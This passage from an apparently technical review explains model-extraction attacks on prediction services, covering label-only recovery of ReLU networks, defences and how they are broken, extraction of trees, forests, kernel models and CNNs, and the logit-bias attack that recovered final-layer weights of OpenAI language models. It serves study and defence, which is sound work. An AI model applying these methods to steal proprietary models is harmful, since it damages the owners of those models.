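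Other 2026 papers made individual steps practical. Chen, Tang and colleagues found a faster way to group dual points, which took about a minute for 2,000 points, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method. Using labels alone, they recovered the signatures of the first two layers, and of 26 neurons in the third, of an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with about 2.1 billion label queries.

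Tang and colleagues recovered all 320 signs in an MNIST network and all 512 in a CIFAR-10 network, but gave the attack the signatures and the earlier layers. They found that the older voting method was right only about 53% of the time in several deep layers, barely better than guessing.

Ito and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and were trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The attack recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on. Each copy gave the same label as its target on more than 98% of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs, but these inputs don't look like digits or clothing, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on real images.

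| Work | Target | Steps done with labels alone | Help from inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 832 hidden neurons | No complete extraction of this network | Gradients, neuron identities and states |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | MNIST, 4 layers of 64 | Signatures of two layers and part of a third | None for these signatures |
| Tang and colleagues | MNIST, 320 hidden neurons | All signs | Signatures and earlier layers |
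| Ito and colleagues | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 4 or 6 layers of 16 | Whole attack | None |

Returning only labels therefore no longer fully protects small trained networks, but it still makes extraction slow and expensive. At $0.50 per thousand queries, recovering just the second layer of the 64-neuron network would cost about $900,000. At 100 milliseconds per query, roughly the delay that Tramèr and colleagues saw on Amazon, sending those queries one after another would take more than five years.

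### Perturbed probabilities

A service can distort its probabilities while keeping the most likely label unchanged. One such defence, the reverse sigmoid, subtracts a second sigmoid-shaped term so that different logits can give the same answer. For example, suppose the service returns

$$ \tilde p = \sigma(z) - 0.8\,\big(\sigma(0.2z) - 0.5\big). $$

If a defense changes the model's output so that logits of 1 and 10.25 both give an answer of about 0.691, an attacker can't simply invert the answer to recover the logit. But an honest user also can't tell whether the true probability is 0.73 or 0.99996, which makes the confidence value nearly useless.

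An attacker can also recover the direction of the weights despite the distortion. The returned value is a fixed function $G(w \cdot x + \beta)$ of the logit, so its gradient is $G'(w \cdot x + \beta)\,w$. Wherever the slope of $G$ isn't zero, comparing the outputs for $d+1$ nearby inputs reveals $w$ up to a factor. The attacker can still locate the boundary by finding where the label changes. An attacker who knows the formula for $G$ can then find this factor from an input near the boundary, where small logits still give distinct answers.

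An attacker who doesn't know a perturbation's formula can try to learn how to undo it. *ADS-C* (2026) notes that this can work when the perturbation is a fixed function of the input. Its own approach changes the perturbation with each query to harm the training of a copy. Prediction poisoning, which *Let Them Steal* (2026) reviews, also tries to mislead an attacker who trains on the answers. Success against such an attacker is weak evidence that a defence would stop one who solves equations. *Let Them Steal* also notes that stronger perturbations harm honest users more.

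### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a random output can reveal about a chosen secret. A 2019 defence, BDPL, applies this idea near the decision boundary, where label-only attacks get most of their information. A simple version is randomised response. For inputs close to the boundary, the service gives the true label with probability $e^{\epsilon}/(1+e^{\epsilon})$ and the wrong one otherwise. With the privacy parameter $\epsilon$ set to 1, about 73% of these answers are correct.

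The protection weakens as the attacker collects more answers. If the service draws fresh noise each time, a majority vote over 25 queries gives the right label more than 99% of the time, so a line search still works with about 25 times as many queries. If the service always returns the same answer to a given input, the attacker can query slightly different inputs and fit a boundary to the noisy labels. The noise also gives the wrong decision to 27% of honest users near the boundary, such as borderline applicants in a lending model.

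Differentially private training protects the training records rather than the model's parameters. It limits how much any single record can affect the model, and the guarantee still holds if the owner publishes every weight. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores the data and sets $w$ and $\beta$ to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about the training records, but an attacker can recover its parameters exactly. They suggest applying differential privacy to the parameters themselves, but leave open how this would work and how much noise it would require.

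### Training a network to resist extraction

In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) proposed what they describe as the first defence against attacks that recover ReLU networks layer by layer. During training, a penalty pushes pairs of neurons towards similar weights. The paired neurons should then switch on and off at nearly the same inputs, so the attacker measures a mixture of their signatures. The service doesn't have to change its answers, but a stronger penalty can reduce accuracy. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

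Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the attack could usually still measure the neurons separately but then grouped the measurements wrongly. The old rule assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their weights agreed. For instance, a rule that requires three matching entries would assign (1, −2, 3, 0.5) and (1, −2, 3, 4) to one neuron. The new rule compares all the entries and the biases. It raised recovery of first-layer signatures from 0% to 100% on six protected MNIST networks, with relative errors of at most $2\times10^{-7}$. These tests used raw outputs and covered only the layer that the defence protects.

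### Monitoring and pricing

*ADS-C* criticises the assumption, on which query monitoring relies, that an attacker's queries look unusual. The assumption is especially weak for a logistic regression that returns precise probabilities, because 109 ordinary-looking records can be enough to extract a model with 109 parameters. Line searches are easier to notice, since they produce long runs of nearly identical inputs on both sides of the decision boundary. Rounding or removing the confidence values can therefore make monitoring more useful by forcing the attacker to use line searches. But an applicant checking how much more income would change a decision sends similar queries, and an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts.

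Charging for predictions deters extraction only if the queries needed would cost at least as much as the model is worth. Suppose an owner values a logistic regression with 109 parameters at $10,000. With exact confidence values, extraction takes 109 queries, so each would have to cost about $92. With labels alone and 50 queries per parameter, the price would be about $1.84. *Let Them Steal* also reviews a proof-of-work scheme, which makes the user's computer solve a puzzle before each answer. The answers stay accurate, but a puzzle hard enough to deter someone who needs only 109 answers would also burden ordinary customers.

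## Which other model types resist better?

Some models resist extraction because their outputs don't give an attacker solvable equations, and others because extraction takes too many queries. For certain random or specially constructed neural networks, there are proofs that no efficient attack exists. Ordinary trained models usually lack such a proof, and a better attack can overcome the other two obstacles.

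### Decision trees

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether an applicant is over 40, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same class and confidence value. With numeric features, the leaves divide the input space into boxes.

Equation solving fails on decision trees because thresholds affect the answer only by determining which leaf a query reaches. If the leaf for ages 41 to 60 returns 0.83, queries at ages 45 and 55 both return 0.83, and the attacker can't turn either answer into an equation for the threshold of 40.

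Tramèr and colleagues searched for the thresholds directly, with a method they call path-finding. It identifies each leaf by its class and confidence value. This often works because the confidence value depends on the training examples that reached the leaf, so different leaves tend to return different values.

Their example has two features, size (from 0 to 100) and colour. The attacker starts with a red object of size 50 and notes the identifier. Queries at sizes 0 and 100 return two other identifiers, so there is a threshold on each side. Binary search finds these thresholds at 40 and 60, in about 17 steps each for a precision of 0.001. The attacker then tries the other colours at size 50 to see which stay in the same leaf. The complete rule for this leaf turns out to be red, with a size above 40 and at most 60. Each new identifier found along the way marks another leaf, where the attacker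 repeats the process.

If every leaf has its own identifier, the search finds the whole tree. Each leaf is a box, so if two inputs differ in one feature and land in the same leaf, every input between them does too, and the search can skip that interval. But if two leaves share an identifier, the ends of an interval can have the same identifier while lying in different leaves, and the search then misses the thresholds between them.

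BigML also accepted queries with missing features. When a query lacked the feature a test needed, the service stopped at that test and returned an answer for that point in the tree. An attacker could therefore start with an empty query and read the tree from the top down, adding one feature at a time to see which one the next test used.

Tramèr and colleagues tried both versions on eight public trees from BigML. They ran the trees locally and discarded any information the online service would not have returned. The agreement figures are for held-out data.

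| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Complete queries only | With incomplete queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 (100%) | 29,609 (100%) |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 (87.20%) | 21,808 (99.70%) |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 (92.45%) | 4,013 (100%) |
| GSS Survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 (99.98%) | 2,752 (100%) |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 (100%) | 7,390 (100%) |
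| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 (99.13%) | 4,081 (99.81%) |
| Medical Cover | 49 | 49 | 5,966 (100%) | 1,788 (100%) |
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 (100%) | 1,150 (100%) |

The search perfectly recovered every tree whose leaves had distinct identifiers. The Steak Survey tree has only 28 identifiers for 193 leaves, and with complete queries the search reached only a fraction of them. Incomplete queries made up most of the shortfall, but the extracted copies of three trees with shared identifiers still differed slightly from the originals on held-out or random inputs.

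The researchers also attacked the German Credit tree live, from a second BigML account. The attack took 1,150 queries and 631 seconds, and it recovered the tree exactly even though two leaves shared an identifier. BigML's prices started at $0.10 to $5 per thousand queries, depending on the subscription, so the 29,609 queries for the 318-leaf tree would have cost about $3 to $148.

Rounding protects some trees better than it protects logistic regression, because it can give two leaves the same identifier, which an attacker can't undo with more queries. Rounding confidence values to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but two trees gained no protection until the service rounded to two decimals. Rounding confidence values didn't help regression trees, because their leaves return real-valued predictions that were already unique.

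Tramèr and colleagues did not test trees that return only labels. They expected training a copy to work poorly, because tree-learning algorithms choose each test greedily. *TrEEStealer* (2026) needs no identifiers because it exploits side channels, the traces a computation leaves in the hardware. It targets a tree running inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor. In tests of the attack's search procedure, the copies always matched their targets perfectly. However, the attacker has to observe the machine, not just the prediction interface.

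### Random forests and other ensembles

A random forest combines the predictions of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such ensembles would resist extraction better, leaving attackers with a coarse approximation, but they did not test this.

Some ensembles are probably easy to extract. Suppose each tree has only one test, and the service returns the sum of the trees' outputs. If one tree adds 0.3 for sizes above 40 and another adds 0.5 for ages above 30, a line search along size finds a step of 0.3 at 40, whatever the age. The attacker can recover each feature's steps separately, so the number of queries grows only with the number of thresholds. With deeper trees, the height of a step depends on the other features, and the attacker may have to measure it in many places.

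*From Counterfactuals to Trees* describes an exact attack on trees and forests that works when the service returns counterfactual explanations. The attacker starts with a box that covers the whole input space, queries its centre, and asks for the nearest point in the box with a different class. In the paper's example, the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. The attacker splits the box there and repeats the process in both halves. If a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same class, so the attacker can label the whole box without splitting it further.

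When no boxes are left, the attacker has a proof that the copy gives the same class as the target everywhere. Agreement on test data doesn't prove this, and neither does path-finding when leaves share identifiers. For a forest, the copy is a single tree with the same decision boundary, so the attacker doesn't recover the individual trees.

The weakness is the number of boxes. With $n$ thresholds spread over $m$ features, the attack takes at most

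$$ 2\left(1+\frac{n}{m}\right)^m - 1 $$

queries. For 20 thresholds on two features, that is 241. For 20 thresholds spread evenly over ten features, it is 118,097, although someone who already knew the model could verify it with as few as 41. The paper proves that no other method based on repeatedly dividing the space can improve on this worst-case ratio.

In the experiments, the attack recovered single trees with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. The forests were all trained on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records with five features, three of them binary. The number of queries grew more slowly than the total number of nodes in the forest, because many trees repeated the same distinctions. However, having only five features limits how quickly the number of boxes can grow, so these results provide little evidence about how the attack would perform on a forest with a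 hundred numeric features.

The attack also relies on unusual access to explanations. The service has to find the exact nearest counterfactual inside any box the attacker chooses, and the experiments used an optimisation solver for this. An earlier paper, *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020), reported that copies trained on predictions and counterfactuals reached high fidelity with few queries, but training does not guarantee that a copy is equivalent to the original. In the later experiments, approximate counterfactuals helped training-based attacks more than exact ones did, probably because they were more varied.

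Forests therefore resist mainly because extracting them takes many queries, and the evidence for this is thin. An attacker who gets only ordinary predictions has no known exact method that is comparable, but nobody has shown that one can't exist.

### Kernel models

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a linear boundary. A kernel SVM gets a curved boundary by first transforming the features. It does this implicitly, through a kernel function $K(x,x')$ that measures the similarity between an input and selected training points.

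With a polynomial kernel, the transformation only adds products of features. For two features and the kernel $(x \cdot x' + 1)^2$, the boundary has the form

$$ a + bx_1 + cx_2 + dx_1^2 + ex_1x_2 + fx_2^2 = 0. $$

This is linear in the unknown coefficients, so every point on the boundary gives one linear equation. Suppose the attacker finds boundary points at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first four give $b = c = 0$ and $d = f = -a$, and the last gives $e = 0$. The boundary is therefore the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, and the label of any point inside it determines which class is inside and which is outside.

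Tramèr and colleagues pointed out this reduction to the linear case but reported no experiment on it. The number of queries needed depends on the number of products of features. With 105 features, a quadratic kernel has 5,671 coefficients. If finding each boundary point takes about 20 label queries, the attack needs around 113,000 queries. A cubic kernel has 204,156 coefficients and would need about 4 million.

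The more common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $K(x,x') = e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$, corresponds to an infinite list of transformed features, so this method doesn't work. Tramèr and colleagues instead trained copies, choosing queries near the copy's current boundary and trying several values of $\gamma$. With 2,050 queries on average, the copies agreed with their targets on more than 99% of inputs, which is good enough for many purposes but isn't exact recovery.

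This doesn't prove that RBF models are safe. An RBF model still has a finite number of parameters, namely the training points it stores and their weights. The SVMs in these tests returned only labels, which makes solving for those parameters much harder.

Kernel logistic regression returns probabilities, so it does provide equations. Its logit for class $i$ is

$$ z_i = \sum_{r=1}^{s} \alpha_{i,r}\,K(x,x_r) + \beta_i , $$

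where $x_1,\dots,x_s$ are actual training examples. The equations are non-linear because the training examples are inside the kernel, but anyone who solves them obtains the private data along with the model.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits, each with 64 pixels. The model had 1,490 unknowns: 1,280 pixel values, 200 weights (one per image for each of the ten classes), and 10 biases. They made 5,000 queries, each returning ten probabilities, and used the resulting 50,000 equations to fit all the unknowns by gradient descent. The recovered images shown in the paper clearly resemble the stored ones.

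That attack assumed that the attacker knew how many images the model stored. Guessing too high would not hurt the attack, because the extra images can have zero weight. An attacker who guessed far too low could still learn something about the training images. When the researchers used a copy with only ten images to attack a model that stored all 1,257 training images, the copy's images looked like averages of the digits in each class.

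The evidence comes from one data set and a visual comparison, and no major prediction service offered kernel logistic regression at the time. Still, the model shows that equations that are harder to solve don't always give better protection. Extracting an ordinary logistic regression exposes only its weights.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel (unrelated to the kernels above), at every position in an image, so it has far fewer unknown parameters than a fully connected layer. The first layer of LeNet-5, which applies six 5-by-5 kernels to a 32-by-32 image, has 4,704 neurons but only 156 parameters. A fully connected layer of the same size would have 4.8 million weights.

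Pooling usually follows, combining small groups of neighbouring neurons. Average pooling is linear, so the 2020 attack on fully connected ReLU networks extends to it easily. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each group. A ReLU neuron outputs zero at its critical point, so if any other neuron in the group is positive, max pooling discards the zero and the network's output has no kink there. If the other three neurons in a group of four were each positive half the time, independently, only one critical point in eight would be visible.

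In 2026, researchers who had extracted networks with average pooling still described max pooling as a persistent challenge. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) overcame it in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* by using a kink that max pooling creates. When two neurons in a group tie for the largest value, a small change to the input switches which one is selected, and the slope of the output changes abruptly.

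Take a one-dimensional image $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ and the kernel (2, −1). The two neurons compute $2x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_2 - x_3$, plus the same bias. Where they tie, the jump is proportional to the difference between their weight vectors:

$$ (2,-1,0) - (0,2,-1) = (2,-3,1). $$

For an unknown kernel $(k_1,k_2)$, this difference would be $(k_1,\,k_2-k_1,\,-k_2)$. The first and last entries give the kernel up to a common factor, and the middle entry serves as a check. The shared bias cancels, so the attacker needs at least one visible ReLU critical point to recover the bias. Such a point also helps determine the sign, because all the neurons that max pooling didn't select there must be negative.

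Like most attacks on fully connected networks, this attack assumes a known architecture and raw outputs. It recovered all the convolutional parameters of five small networks. For a modern version of LeNet-5, this took about 164 million queries, and the largest parameter error was about $6 \times 10^{-9}$. The attack also recovered 93.33% of the weights in the network's first fully connected layer, but not the rest, because some neurons were always off or always on. It recovered all of a reduced version, which had one fully connected hidden layer of 20 neurons, with about 211 million queries.

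LeNet-5's two convolutional layers have only 2,572 parameters, but the attack used about 64,000 queries per parameter, compared with at most 312 per weight in the fully connected networks that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted in 2020. At $0.50 per thousand queries, extracting both layers would cost about $82,000. A similar network with one kernel in each of its two convolutional layers took only about 34,000 queries in total.

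An attacker may not need to know the architecture either. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) infers it from the weight vectors that existing attacks recover. In a convolutional layer, a neuron's weight vector is zero outside the patch of the image that the kernel covers. The size of the patch gives the kernel size, and the distance between neighbouring patches gives the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step). A vector without zeros indicates a fully connected layer. The number of different kernels gives the number of output channels, and the pairs of neurons that tie reveal the pooling groups.

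The method works with raw outputs or labels, because attacks in both settings recover the same vectors. Liu and colleagues report that it exactly identified the architecture of every network they tested, with few extra queries. It depends on another attack to supply the vectors, so that attack's limits on size and precision still apply.

Max pooling thus blocked one extraction method, but researchers later found another that works despite it. Convolutional networks are now protected only by the number of queries and the precision of the answers that an attack requires. Both probably matter much more for large image models than for LeNet-5.

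### What the hardness theorems prove

Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks take an enormous number of queries to extract, even when the attacker sees exact logits. Their construction hides a small bump in an otherwise flat function. Three ReLU neurons can make a tent over an interval from $a$ to $b$:

$$ T(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right). $$

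The tent is zero outside the interval and peaks in the middle. The network builds one tent on each of $k$ features, scales them to a height of 1, adds them up, subtracts $k-1$ and applies another ReLU. The result is positive only if the input is inside all $k$ intervals. (The paper divides each tent by $b-a$, which makes it only half as high as the argument requires. Dividing by half that amount fixes the proof.)

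If each feature can take $p$ values, there are $p^k$ possible places for the bump. Each query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so the attacker needs about $p^k$ queries in the worst case. For ten features with 256 values each, as in 8-bit images, that is about $10^{24}$ queries. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, but it applies only when the copy must be right on every input. In this example, a copy that always returns zero takes no queries and is wrong on only one input in about $10^{24}$.

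A decision tree can compute the same kind of function, but how hard it is to extract depends on what the service returns. If the service returns only labels, the tree is as hard to extract as the network. If it returns a unique identifier for the leaf each query reaches, path-finding locates the hidden box in a few thousand queries at most, because the surrounding leaves reveal its edges. If it returns an exact counterfactual, one query at a point outside the box is enough to find the box.

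The same researchers' proof that checking two networks for equality is NP-hard also uses a hidden bump. It builds a network that is non-zero only where some subset of given numbers adds up to a chosen total, so finding a difference from the zero network means finding such a subset. This concerns verification and doesn't prevent extraction. Carlini and colleagues compared their copies with the targets on about a billion inputs and found that some were extremely accurate even though the weight-matching procedure, which could have proved a bound on the error, had failed.

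Other theorems make copying hard on average over the inputs, and not just at one hidden spot. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove several such results for ReLU networks, each with a different kind of access:

- **Statistical queries.** The learner sees only averages over the data, with small errors. No such learner can efficiently learn every polynomial-size network with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs. This needs no cryptographic assumption and covers many training methods, including noisy gradient descent.
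- **Random examples.** The learner sees exact outputs at random Gaussian inputs. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn all of these two-hidden-layer networks, assuming that a problem called Learning with Rounding is hard.
- **Chosen queries.** The learner sees exact outputs at any inputs it likes. Learning is still infeasible for some networks whose depth is a fixed constant, assuming that either the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem or Learning with Errors is hard. Both are standard assumptions in cryptography.

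Only the result on chosen queries applies to attacks in which a customer picks the inputs. Its proof uses pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and produce outputs that look random to anyone without it. A ReLU network of constant depth can compute such a function, so an efficient way to copy every network of that depth would break the function's security. Additional neurons convert real-valued inputs into bits and suppress the output where the conversion is unreliable.

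Extracting a linear model from rounded answers is easy. Learning with Rounding, a similar cryptographic problem, is harder because it uses modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum. An answer then no longer shows whether the underlying sum was large or small, so ordinary least squares doesn't help.

Choosing the inputs provably makes shallow networks easier to recover. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every ReLU network with one hidden layer, with the copy's error measured on Gaussian inputs. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) covers networks with two hidden layers and an output layer. Its algorithm recovers most such networks in which the first hidden layer has fewer neurons than both the input and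 the second hidden layer. The weights must be in general position, meaning that there are no special coincidences among them.

These results are compatible with the hardness theorems. The theorem for two hidden layers applies to learners who see random examples, while Daniely and Granot choose their queries and exclude exceptional networks. The theorem for chosen queries applies only to networks of at least some larger, unspecified constant depth. In 2022, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues described the gap as open and linked it to an old question about how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be.

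### Why a trained network gets little help from these theorems

A worst-case theorem implies that a class contains networks that are hard to extract, but not that training produces them. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted trained ReLU networks even though the same class contains the hidden-bump networks. Their attack relies on neurons switching on and off often enough for a random search to find them, as the neurons in their target networks did.

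Something like the hidden bump occurs in practice when a neuron almost never switches. Ito, Miura and Todo showed that finding the point where it switches can take exponentially many queries. But very few inputs put the neuron in its unusual state, so a copy that misses that state can still be accurate. An owner could also add a hidden bump to a trained model. The attacker would then fail to get an exact copy, but the copy they did get would be almost as useful.

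Pseudorandom networks resist even approximate copying, but they make poor classifiers because their outputs show no pattern that training could find. A useful model comes from an efficient training method that found a pattern in examples, so an attacker with similar inputs can run a similar method on the target's answers. This will often produce a copy that does the task well, though the attacker may still be unable to recover the target's weights.

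The algorithms with guarantees also don't cover most deployed networks, which have more than two hidden layers. They assume general position, which is a mild condition for random weights, but training can violate it by creating dead or duplicate neurons. Zhao and colleagues conclude that theory can't yet quantify the basic limits of extraction under different constraints. The best evidence that a particular trained network resists extraction is therefore that known attacks have failed on it, which is weaker than a proof and can go out of date quickly.

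### How the model types compare

The figures below are the resources required for the best documented attack on each model type. They aren't directly comparable across types, because the targets differ in size and the services return different information.

| Model type | Best known attack | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with distinct leaf answers | Path-finding (Tramèr and colleagues) | 1,788 queries for 49 leaves; 29,609 for 318 | Strong: exact recovery of all three trees tested locally |
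| Decision tree with shared leaf answers | Path-finding with incomplete queries | 1,150 queries for 26 leaves; 2,752 to 21,808 for 109 to 219 | Good: one exact live extraction, but some copies incomplete |
| Random forest | Splitting boxes with exact counterfactuals (*From Counterfactuals to Trees*) | Exponential in the number of features at worst | Proof of exactness; forests tested on one small data set |
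| SVM, polynomial kernel | Reduction to a linear model | About 113,000 label queries for a quadratic kernel with 105 features (calculated) | Sound algebra, no reported experiment |
| SVM, RBF kernel | Training a copy | 2,050 label queries for over 99% agreement | Moderate: approximate copies only |
| Kernel logistic regression | Fitting weights and training points together | 5,000 queries for 20 stored images | Limited: one data set, compared by eye |
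| Small convolutional network, max pooling | Kinks where two neurons tie (Chen and colleagues) | 164 million queries for LeNet-5's convolutional layers | Good for small networks with raw outputs |
| ReLU network, two hidden layers | Polynomial-time query algorithm (Daniely and Granot) | Polynomial in the size of the network | Proof, for most networks of certain shapes |
| Specially constructed deeper ReLU network | No efficient attack possible if standard cryptography is secure | More than polynomial | Conditional proof that doesn't cover typical trained networks |

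## Which parts of a large language model are exposed to the same algebra?

The last layer of a large language model is a softmax regression, and in 2024 two research teams used linear algebra to extract information about it from commercial services. The layers before it are much better protected, because an attacker can neither choose their inputs nor see their outputs.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. All the layers except the last turn a prompt $p$ into a vector $g(p)$ of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary, and applies the softmax:

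$$ \text{probabilities} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W\,g(p)\big). $$

Each token is a class, and the hidden state $g(p)$ takes the place of the features. In an ordinary softmax regression, the attacker knows the features, so taking log-ratios gives linear equations in the weights. In a language model, the attacker knows neither the weights $W$ nor $g(p)$, so every equation contains products of unknowns.

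### What the logits reveal

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden state. The first LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Since the $h$ numbers in the hidden state determine all $l$ logits, the logits can vary in only $h$ independent directions.

Take a model with a vocabulary of five tokens, a hidden width of two, and the matrix

$$ W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}. $$

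The attacker sends three prompts and, for now, sees the logits directly:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0, 1) |
| B | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 3, −1) |
| C | (3, 0) | (3, 0, 3, 6, −3) |

The logits for C are twice those for B minus those for A. The logits for any further prompt are also some combination of A's and B's. The number of linearly independent logit vectors, called the rank, therefore stops growing at two. This is the hidden width, so the attacker learns the width without knowing any of the hidden states.

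The logits for A and B also give a version of the matrix. Placed side by side as columns, they form

$$ \tilde W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = W \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}. $$

The attacker has $W$ multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix $G$, whose columns are the two secret hidden states. A model with last layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}g(p)$ gives exactly the same answers. $G$ has $h^2$ unknown entries, compared with $lh$ entries in $W$, a ratio of about 4% for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

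Real answers contain small numerical errors, which make every new vector look slightly independent of the others. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore collect more than $h$ vectors and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits the data into independent directions and gives each a size, its singular value. The singular values drop sharply once the remaining directions reflect only numerical error. The number of directions before the drop gives the width, and the directions themselves give $\tilde W$.

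The method was tested on six open models whose widths are known. For five of them, including a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, the estimated width was within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because about a dozen of its directions are so weak that they disappear at low numerical precision.

### Getting logits from a restricted interface

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it accepted a *logit bias*, a number that the customer could add to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. Customers use it to block particular words or make them more likely.

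An attacker can use it to bring any token into the top five. Let $R$ be the token that is already most likely, and add a large bias $B$ to token $i$. If the service returns log-probabilities $y_R$ and $y_i$, their difference is a log-ratio, which gives the gap between the two original logits:

$$ z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B. $$

Each query reveals four such differences, since $R$ takes up one of the five places. The differences are enough because they are also linear in the hidden state. To find the width $h$, the attacker needs only the differences for slightly more than $h$ tokens on each of slightly more than $h$ prompts. This takes about $h^2/4$ queries, or about 4.2 million for a width of 4,096.

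Hiding the log-probabilities slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The bias at which this happens equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's logit. Label-only attacks on linear classifiers use the same line search. The best version took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the service returned log-probabilities.

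### The attack on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues attacked five of its models that were available in January 2024.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
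| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers extracted the full matrix only for ada and babbage. To check it, they found the $h \times h$ matrix that best aligned their copy with the true weights and measured the remaining error, which was about 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open models, a randomly initialised matrix had an error of about 0.02. The recovery is therefore accurate, but much less precise than the 2020 attack of Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov on small ReLU networks.

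Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, whose singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and corrupted answers can only raise the estimate. This is weak evidence, since another OpenAI model, babbage-002, has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

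The space that a model's logits occupy can serve as a signature for checking what a provider is serving, because even neighbouring training checkpoints of the same model occupy different spaces. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers.

Knowing the space also means that later outputs take fewer queries to collect. Suppose a fourth prompt to the small model gives logits of 4 and 5 for the first two tokens. The only combination of A and B that matches both is 2A + B, so the other three logits must be 9, 3 and 1. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the queries needed for a full output from at least 20,000 to about 800.

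### What the providers changed

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One of the paper's recommendations is to refuse queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on this kind of cost to deter attackers. They warned that it might not be enough, since someone only has to find the space once and anyone can then share it.

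Removing the logit bias would have stopped both teams' methods, but customers would have lost a useful feature. A provider can also disguise the model's width by adding columns to $W$ and feeding them random noise. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 wide, with little effect on its predictions.

These changes date from 2024, and interfaces change often. A service is exposed to the cheap version of the attack if it returns log-probabilities and lets a logit bias affect them.

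### Narrowing the ambiguity

Most language models normalise the hidden state just before the last layer, which in the simplest case scales it to a fixed length. This gives the attacker another equation. Once $\tilde W$ is known, each answer reveals the vector $c = G^{-1}g(p)$. If every hidden state has length 1, then

$$ c^{\top}(G^{\top}G)\,c = 1. $$

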